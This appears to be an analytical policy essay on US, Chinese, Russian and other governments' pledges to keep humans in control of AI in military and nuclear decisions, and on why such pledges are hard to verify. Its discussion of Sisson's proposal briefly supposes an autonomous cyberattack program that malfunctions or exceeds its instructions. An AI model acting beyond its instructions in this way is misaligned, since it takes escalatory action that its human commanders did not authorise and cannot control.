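His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific. Back in the United States on 20 November, he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The quotations come from a Reuters story that AsiaOne published as *Trump,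 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Bessent called this one of the main achievements of the trip. He had reason to present it that way, because the trip had produced little on trade, his own area, and he named no specific result from the trade discussion. But he gave the same basic account three times in one interview, so he did not misspeak.

### What the two governments wrote down

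China published a written account of the Shenzhen meeting within hours. The English version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account does not include what Bessent described, and it does not mention military decisions, nuclear weapons or Lima.

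*习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), the Chinese version, is longer but has the same line on AI. It uses the verb 确保 ("ensure"), which is stronger than the "maintain" used in Lima and in Xi's September remarks because the two countries would have to bring something about. But the sentence is Xi's proposal for what they "should" do. The Chinese account attributes one decision to both sides, which is to draw up an "action plan" for the relationship, and it doesn't connect that plan with AI.

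Bessent's interview is the fullest public American account of the AI discussion. The White House's *ICYMI* (2026) promotes an interview that Trump gave to Fox News from Shenzhen and lists super intelligence among its subjects. It is unclear whether the White House also published a readout of the meeting. Bessent did not cite the Lima statement in the remarks that Reuters quoted, though it would have helped him show that China had accepted the idea before. He may not have known about it, or may not have wanted to share the credit with Biden.

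Bessent could be right even though China's account omits his point. China's main English readout of the Lima meeting had also omitted military AI, which a second text then covered. Beijing may have preferred not to publicise a limit on its armed forces. Alternatively, Xi may have made a general remark about human control that Trump's team later remembered as an agreement about war. Nothing published so far rules out any of these explanations.

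Reports from only one of the two governments call for caution, because their accounts have differed on a smaller matter. CBS News reported that, after the September visit, the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In the Chinese account of Shenzhen, Trump uses 超级智能 ("super intelligence"), but Xi still uses 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence"). If the White House overstated that agreement, it could also have overstated one about military decisions.

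### Wider than Lima, and vaguer

If Bessent's account is accurate, the Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the Lima statement does. The Lima statement does not cover, for example, an AI-planned conventional attack on the other side's nuclear forces. Under the Shenzhen understanding, a person would have to be involved in launching such an attack, because it would surely count as a major military operation. The same would apply to a blockade of Taiwan or a large missile strike on an American base.

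The understanding is also much harder to interpret, because Bessent's versions differ. His first covers "any military decisions", and the other two cover only major actions or operations. Warships in both navies carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, since a sailor might not react in time. Under the first version, both countries would break the agreement whenever they used that mode. Under the other two they probably would not, because shooting down one missile would hardly count as a major operation. Nobody has explained what makes an operation major. For example, a cyberattack that disabled an early-warning network might involve no explosions but still be one of the most dangerous things either country could do.

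"Involved" is weaker than "control". If a program decided to fire nuclear weapons and an officer typed in the codes, a human would have been involved but would not have controlled the decision. Bessent's phrase "military decisions that SI makes" even implies that the machine decides. His ban on autonomous action would help in the most extreme case, where no human takes part. For nuclear weapons, though, the 2024 statement gives better protection, and the two governments would lose some of it if they came to treat the Shenzhen understanding as a replacement.

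| Text | What it says about human control | Nuclear weapons named? | Who put it in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima statement, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Both governments |
| Xi in Washington, September 2026 | Humans keep control of AI technology | No | China |
| Xi in Shenzhen, November 2026 | AI always stays under human control | No | China |
| Bessent on Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans are involved in military decisions, or at least major ones | No | Neither, as far as is known |

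In late November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. So far, the evidence for the understanding is a television interview. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If both countries' readouts of that meeting included a sentence about military decisions, the Shenzhen understanding would have the same standing as the Lima statement.

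### The declaration with Russia

On the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, they also met Vladimir Putin there, and the three presidents issued a joint declaration. The first three of its four points concern reform of the United Nations, oil supplies and the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), the presidents reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration does not mention AI.

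In form, this is a firmer commitment than the Lima statement. The three countries agreed on one text, and Washington published it too, as the White House's *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Each government's title lists its own country first. The declaration also promises a dialogue, which gives officials a specific task that the Lima statement did not. That promise was timely because the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons had expired in February.

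The fourth point could easily have included a sentence on human control. Two of the three governments had already affirmed the principle, and Russia had addressed the subject in its report to the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that year. The omission is weak evidence that anyone objected, since the declaration is very short and leaves out nearly every other nuclear question. But Sullivan has written that Russia opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, and one would expect that opposition to affect a text that needs Russia's consent. The new dialogue could still take up AI, but nobody has published an agenda or a date for it.

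### Russia

Russia accepts, at least in its own documents, that a person decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Its nuclear doctrine, which Putin revised three days after the Lima meeting, reserves that decision for the president. It also lists reliable information about a missile launch against Russia as one of the conditions for using nuclear weapons. Russia therefore openly links the decision to its early-warning system, but the doctrine does not explain how people will check the system's warnings.

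The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter, the semi-automatic Soviet retaliation system, still existed and was on duty. In July 2025 former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to this "dead hand" in an online argument with Trump, who responded by announcing that he had moved two submarines. Medvedev often makes threats that Russia does not act on. Still, the episode suggests that some Russian politicians find it useful for others to believe that retaliation would be automatic, and a clear promise of human control would weaken that belief.

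Russia's objection to the multilateral texts may have more to do with who writes them. In December 2024, only Russia and North Korea voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI in general. Russia was also not invited to the Seoul summit, and while the war in Ukraine continues, it is unlikely to join a text that the United States promotes. If authorship is the main objection, Russia would be more likely to join a text it helps to write, such as one from the new three-way dialogue.

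### The General Assembly vote

The most direct attempt to make the principle universal came from countries that mostly have no nuclear weapons. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt a resolution called "Possible risks of integration of artificial intelligence in command, control and communication systems of nuclear weapons". The resolution, which is not binding, called for human control and oversight of those systems until countries have eliminated nuclear weapons.

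The resolution is broader than the Lima statement. Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the resolution concerns whole systems, including the sensors and software used before that decision. Its scope is closer to that of the pledge the United States, Britain and France made in 2022.

The United States still voted against it, as did Russia, and China appears to have abstained. About five months after the vote, the Trump administration nonetheless reaffirmed human control by repeating the American human-in-the-loop rule to the other NPT members. That rule goes at least as far as the principle the United States had voted against.

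The likelier objection was to letting other countries set the terms. A yes vote would have invited annual follow-up in the General Assembly, where countries without nuclear weapons have a large majority and often press for disarmament. The Trump administration was also hostile to UN rules on other military technology, and voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons in the same session. China's abstention would be consistent with its record of accepting general statements about human control but avoiding texts that might lead to questions about how its command system works. These explanations are inferences from each country's record.

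The vote shows that the nuclear powers are much more willing to promise human control in their own words than to let others define it or ask about it. Supporters could fairly argue that a government with nothing to hide loses little by voting for a principle it already follows.

### A Coruña and the treaty review

Neither the United States nor China is among the 45 countries that have endorsed the declaration from the third summit on military AI, held in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026. China had not endorsed the Seoul document either, but the Biden administration had endorsed it, including its broad clause on nuclear weapons.

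In spring 2026 the NPT members met in New York for their review conference, where the five recognised nuclear-weapon states might have adopted shared wording on the principle. The conference was the third in a row to end without consensus on a final document, so it produced no agreed text on AI. In their national reports, the United States, Russia and France addressed human control directly, while China did so only by implication.

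Three separate statements are a weaker commitment than one shared text, since each government can use its own terms and drop them when it likes. But they show that the idea has lasted beyond the Biden administration and that Russia does not reject it. Britain, the remaining member of the five, had already promised in its 2022 defence AI strategy to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control however it uses AI.

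### India, Pakistan and North Korea

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and North Korea says it has left, so these four nuclear-armed states took no part in those promises.

| Country | Published position on who decides | Known promise about AI and nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| India | Civilian political leaders authorise retaliation | None |
| Pakistan | A National Command Authority led by the prime minister | None |
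| North Korea | Kim Jong Un, with "automatic" retaliation if his command is in danger | None |
| Israel | Does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons | None |

India's 2003 nuclear doctrine allows only the civilian political leadership to authorise nuclear retaliation, through a council that the prime minister chairs. This implies human control, but the doctrine was written long before the current concern about AI. India did not endorse the texts of the Hague and Seoul summits. Pakistan has supported international rules more than India has, and in 2013 it was the first country to call for a ban on autonomous weapons. But it has kept the option of using nuclear weapons first, and has made no specific promise about AI in its nuclear command.

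Human control may be harder to maintain in South Asia than between the United States and China. India and Pakistan share a border that a missile could cross in a few minutes, which leaves even less time to question a warning than an American president would have. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. It carried no warhead, and Pakistan did not retaliate. India blamed the accident on a failure to follow procedures and dismissed three air force officers. A promise like the one in Lima would have addressed only the decision by people in Pakistan not to treat the missile as an attack, because people were already in control of the launcher when they made the mistake.

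North Korea has published the rule that conflicts most clearly with the Lima principle. A law of September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the country's nuclear forces. If an attack endangers that command system, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", according to a plan decided in advance.

"Automatically" could mean that North Korean officers have been told to launch without waiting for an order if they lose contact with Kim, rather than that a machine would fire. On a loose reading, humans would then still be in control, much like the crew in Perimeter's bunker. The law does not specify, and North Korea has good reason to leave it unclear because it wants to convince the United States and South Korea that killing Kim would not prevent retaliation. A promise of human control would work against that aim, which makes North Korea the least likely of the nuclear-armed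 states to offer one.

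## Could either government show that it is keeping the promise?

The United States and China would each like the other to believe that a machine cannot start a nuclear war on its behalf, whereas North Korea wants its enemies to believe that its retaliation would be automatic. Either government could show that it has a rule requiring a human decision to launch, and probably some of the procedures that follow from it, but neither could currently prove that its forces are unable to launch without that decision.

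### Why software is harder to check than missiles

Arms-control inspectors have mostly checked things they could count or measure. For example, the INF Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which had an identical first stage (Help Net Security, *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*). The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so American inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons that came through the launch canister. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), AI has no equivalent of these physical measurements, which trained experts can confirm independently. Researchers can partly reverse-engineer a neural network, but not well enough to produce evidence that all specialists would accept.

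Inspectors would first have to find a nuclear command system's software, which runs on closed military networks. Satellite photographs of a bunker would not show which programs are inside. BISI's *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* notes that an update can change what a command system does without any visible change to the hardware. Inspectors therefore could not vouch for a system after the day they approved it. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief for part of Biden's term, writes in his reply to Melanie Sisson's Brookings article *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that it is extremely difficult even to tell a drone or satellite that uses AI from one that does not.

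Inspection would also expose secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) draws on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that access that reassures a rival can also show it where to attack. For example, an inspector who learned how a program screens out false alarms would have a good idea of how to create a convincing one.

Washington and Moscow faced this trade-off in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted seven on-site inspections a year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspections. In Lima, Biden and Xi instead made a promise without any provision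 for checking it.

Daley mainly discusses large AI training runs, which governments might monitor through data centres and records of chip use. Such monitoring would do little to verify the Lima statement, because a program that fires missiles when sensors detect explosions needs hardly any computing power. Soviet engineers built the semi-automatic Perimeter system with the electronics of the 1970s and 1980s.

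### What a government could show

A government could try to show that it has a rule, that its procedures follow the rule, or that its forces physically cannot launch without a person. Each claim needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence a government could offer | What outsiders still could not see |
|---|---|---|
| A rule exists | Published doctrine, laws or instructions | Secret exceptions |
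| Procedures follow the rule | Crew duties, training records, test standards | What people would do in a crisis |
| Forces cannot launch without a person | Inspection of every route by which an order can reach a weapon | Any route the inspectors did not know about |

The United States has published its rule, and repeated it in May 2026. China has endorsed the Lima statement and a general principle about weapons. There is much less evidence about procedures. Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describe both governments as opaque about the role of AI in nuclear command. Participants in a discussion summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) knew of no process or metrics for assessing proposals to put more AI into these systems. The Pentagon may have a classified process they had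 not heard of. If so, publishing an outline would be one of the more useful steps Washington could take.

The physical claim is the hardest to prove. If Chinese inspectors visited an American launch centre and confirmed that the missiles would fire only if officers turned their keys, they would have checked only one way of launching them. The United States can also launch its land-based missiles from an aircraft, and the inspectors could not rule out another backup that they had not been told about.

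They might do better to examine the weapon itself, because every route to its use ends there. Many nuclear weapons have a permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming the weapon without a code. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) mentions these locks as a precedent for cooperation on nuclear safety. But a lock proves only that the weapon needs a code, not that a person holds it, since a computer could store and send the code.

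The best physical evidence of human control in either country may be China's practice of storing most of its warheads apart from its missiles. The United States can watch the storage depots and the roads out of them by satellite, but it cannot see inside a building or a closed silo. This evidence will weaken if China keeps more of its missiles ready to fire.

Even proof that a person must act would not show that the person has a real choice. In another reply to Sisson, Sun writes that asserting human control is not enough, because "the credibility and authenticity of that control must be demonstrable". He adds that in many systems that nominally have a human in the loop, the person's role has shrunk to formal approval.

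### The Brookings proposals

In September 2026, Reuters reported that experts from a US–China dialogue had proposed safeguards for military AI. Sisson and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University had made the same proposals a week earlier in *Advancing human control of military AI*, published by Brookings. Both had taken part in the Track II dialogue run by Brookings and Tsinghua University, according to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), AsiaOne's republication of the Reuters story. The story calls the ideas "the Brookings-Tsinghua proposals", but it attributes each one to Sisson or Jiang and does not report that the dialogue as a whole adopted any of them. Neither government has publicly endorsed them.

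Sisson proposes that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or its strategically important infrastructure. She worries about an autonomous program that malfunctions, exceeds its instructions or falls under someone else's control. If such a program broke into a Chinese command network, Beijing might have minutes to work out whether Washington had ordered the attack. Her rule would make accidental attacks less likely, but it would still permit a general to order an attack, and the victim could not tell whether a human had ordered it.

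Jiang proposes a longer list, with explicit red lines against AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons and against AI autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, as well as protections for energy, finance and healthcare. The red line on nuclear use would restate the Lima principle as a prohibition, but compliance would be no easier to check.

He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of automation. Such a definition would be useful even without inspections, and inspectors would need it to know what to look for. The dialogue has made a modest start with two lists of definitions, one by the American experts in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* and one by the Chinese experts. The lists can show where the countries disagree, but someone still has to settle the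 disagreements.

Jiang's last proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other might mistake the response for an attack. A caller could explain that the operation was unauthorised or still under investigation. But China may not answer within the half hour a long-range missile takes to arrive. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused American calls during the "spy balloon" incident of February 2023. She writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days.

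### A promise to leave command networks alone

Kahl would add to the Lima statement a mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other side's NC3. This is stricter than Sisson's rule because it would also forbid AI-enabled attacks that a human had ordered. It would cover forged launch orders and false warning data, which the Lima statement does not. The concern is established in both countries, and American and Chinese experts wrote about it together in *Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite, Lyu et al., 2021).

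The pledge is unusual because each country might discover a breach by searching its own networks for intruders, without inspecting anything on the other side. It could not find a secret launch program in a foreign bunker that way. A skilled intruder might never be found, though, and a country that did find one would still have to work out who was responsible and whether they had used AI.

The main difficulty is deciding what the pledge covers. As Sun notes, many missiles, bombers and satellite links serve both nuclear and conventional forces. In a war over Taiwan, American commanders would want to disrupt the links that guide China's conventional missiles, and some of those links might also carry nuclear orders. China would likewise be tempted to disrupt American satellites. A pledge that covered all shared systems would require both armed forces to give up a great deal, while one that left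 them out would protect much less of the nuclear command system. Spying also complicates the pledge, because software planted to collect intelligence can be used to cause damage, and the victim may not be able to tell which was intended.

### What sailors achieved without inspectors

In a November 2026 article, Lonergan argues that the new SI Dialogue and incident channel should be judged as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and help them communicate. She says they are not arms control, because they limit nothing and have no means of verification or enforcement. By that standard, they would succeed if they made accidental or inadvertent escalation less likely, even if they didn't prove that either government had kept the Lima promise.

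The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which Su and colleagues suggest as a model for rules on military AI, shows what such a measure can do. In the 1960s American and Soviet forces regularly harassed one another at sea, with ships cutting across each other's paths and aircraft flying low over decks. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships twice in two days. These encounters could have started a fight that neither government wanted.

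Under the agreement, ships had to keep clear of one another and signal what they were about to do. Crews were not allowed to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. The two governments exchanged information about collisions through their naval attachés, and officers met every year to review complaints. The agreement did not limit the number of ships or provide for inspections.

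Serious incidents became much less common and stayed that way in the early 1980s, when relations were bad again, which suggests that the agreement did more than reflect the friendlier mood of 1972. Still, an American aircraft carrier and a Soviet submarine collided in 1984, and Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement needed no inspectors because captains could see for themselves whether the other side was following it, for example when an American gun turned towards a Soviet ship. A Chinese officer has no similar way to tell whether a program drafted an American strike plan. The agreement is therefore a good precedent for rules about visible conduct, such as giving notice of an exercise, but a poor one for promises about software. Even rules about visible conduct might fail between the United States and China. Both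 joined a voluntary code for encounters at sea in 2014, and dangerous encounters between their forces have continued.

### Declarations, lists and notifications

Several smaller steps would require no inspections and little negotiation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), sponsored by the State Department, had proposed such confidence-building measures for AI in nuclear command before the Lima statement.

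**Matching declarations.** Su and colleagues suggest that each nuclear-armed state publish its strategy for using AI in its nuclear forces and commit to using it safely. The UN Security Council might then endorse the commitments. Washington and Beijing could each word their own declaration, as they did after Lima. A declaration proves only that a rule exists, and a government could make it too vague to be useful. Lying in a specific declaration would at least be risky, because a defector or an intercepted message might contradict it.

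The two governments could exchange doctrine and testing methods. Officials could explain who assesses a warning and what must happen before it reaches the leader. Kahl suggests exchanging principles for testing military AI and documents about "processes (not code)". For example, American officials could describe how they test early-warning software against false alarms without sharing the software itself. Chinese officials would have to trust the description, but they might learn something that made their own system safer.

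Sun has proposed breaking nuclear systems down into steps, identifying the risks at each one and agreeing on red lines. The two governments might begin with a list of functions closed to AI, covering the decision to fire, the authentication of orders and the release of weapons, while leaving detection open. They would find it harder to agree on assessing warnings and drafting strike options, where AI is both more useful and more likely to mislead a leader. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), Qi Haotian of Peking University identifies a further problem, which is that AI is embedded at many points in complicated loops of people and machines. A person might perform every function on the list while relying on software for all their information.

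**Incident notification.** Qi would limit an emergency channel to establishing whether an AI-related anomaly is real, local, faked or spreading, not settling blame. Officials would send a short standard message giving the time, the sector affected, how confident they were about who was responsible, any signs of deception, and what they were doing to contain the problem. This partly answers Freeman's objection, because leaders could approve the form in advance and let duty officers fill it in. It is unclear whether Xi would give junior officers that freedom. Kahl adds that both sides should promise not to fake official communications with AI and agree on ways to authenticate voice and text messages.

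### Does openness favour the stronger side?

Chinese officials have long argued that a country with a small arsenal needs secrecy to protect it, and that clear intentions, such as no first use, matter more than details about forces. AI strengthens this argument, because Chinese scholars fear it will help the United States find China's mobile missile launchers. From Beijing's point of view, American planners would gain more from a detailed account of Chinese nuclear command than Chinese planners would gain from an American one.

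This argument is strong against inspections but much weaker against declarations. A government can promise that no software can authenticate a launch order without revealing where its missiles are. Secrecy also has a drawback, since the Pentagon tends to prepare for the worst when it cannot see what China is doing. The United States arguably should go first, because it has more weapons and less to lose, and it has already done so by publishing its rule. China has not responded with an equally detailed one.

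Openness can also fail because the other side misreads it. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. A sudden announcement about AI in nuclear command might be misread in the same way, particularly in a crisis. That is a reason to hold these exchanges in calm periods, and often enough that they become routine.

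Others object that AI changes too fast for any agreement to keep up. Perry World House, which is starting a project to find measures that Beijing, Washington and other nuclear powers might accept, considers this overstated. It argues that an agreement need only keep up with how fast armed forces can absorb AI, which takes years. It also sees an advantage in AI's commercial origins, because some of the standards and testing practices are already public and governments could refer to them without revealing a classified programme. Both replies are reasonable, but neither removes the problem of updates. A military can quickly change the software in a system it has already installed, and a public test of the commercial version reveals little about a secret modification.

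The most basic objection to elaborating the promise is that nobody can check whether it is being kept. This matters less for preventing accidents, which both governments want to avoid. An exchange about testing or a quick message during a malfunction could help even if neither side trusted the other very much. But none of these proposals would reliably expose a government that secretly built an automatic system. Each country would have to depend on its intelligence agencies for that, as it does now.
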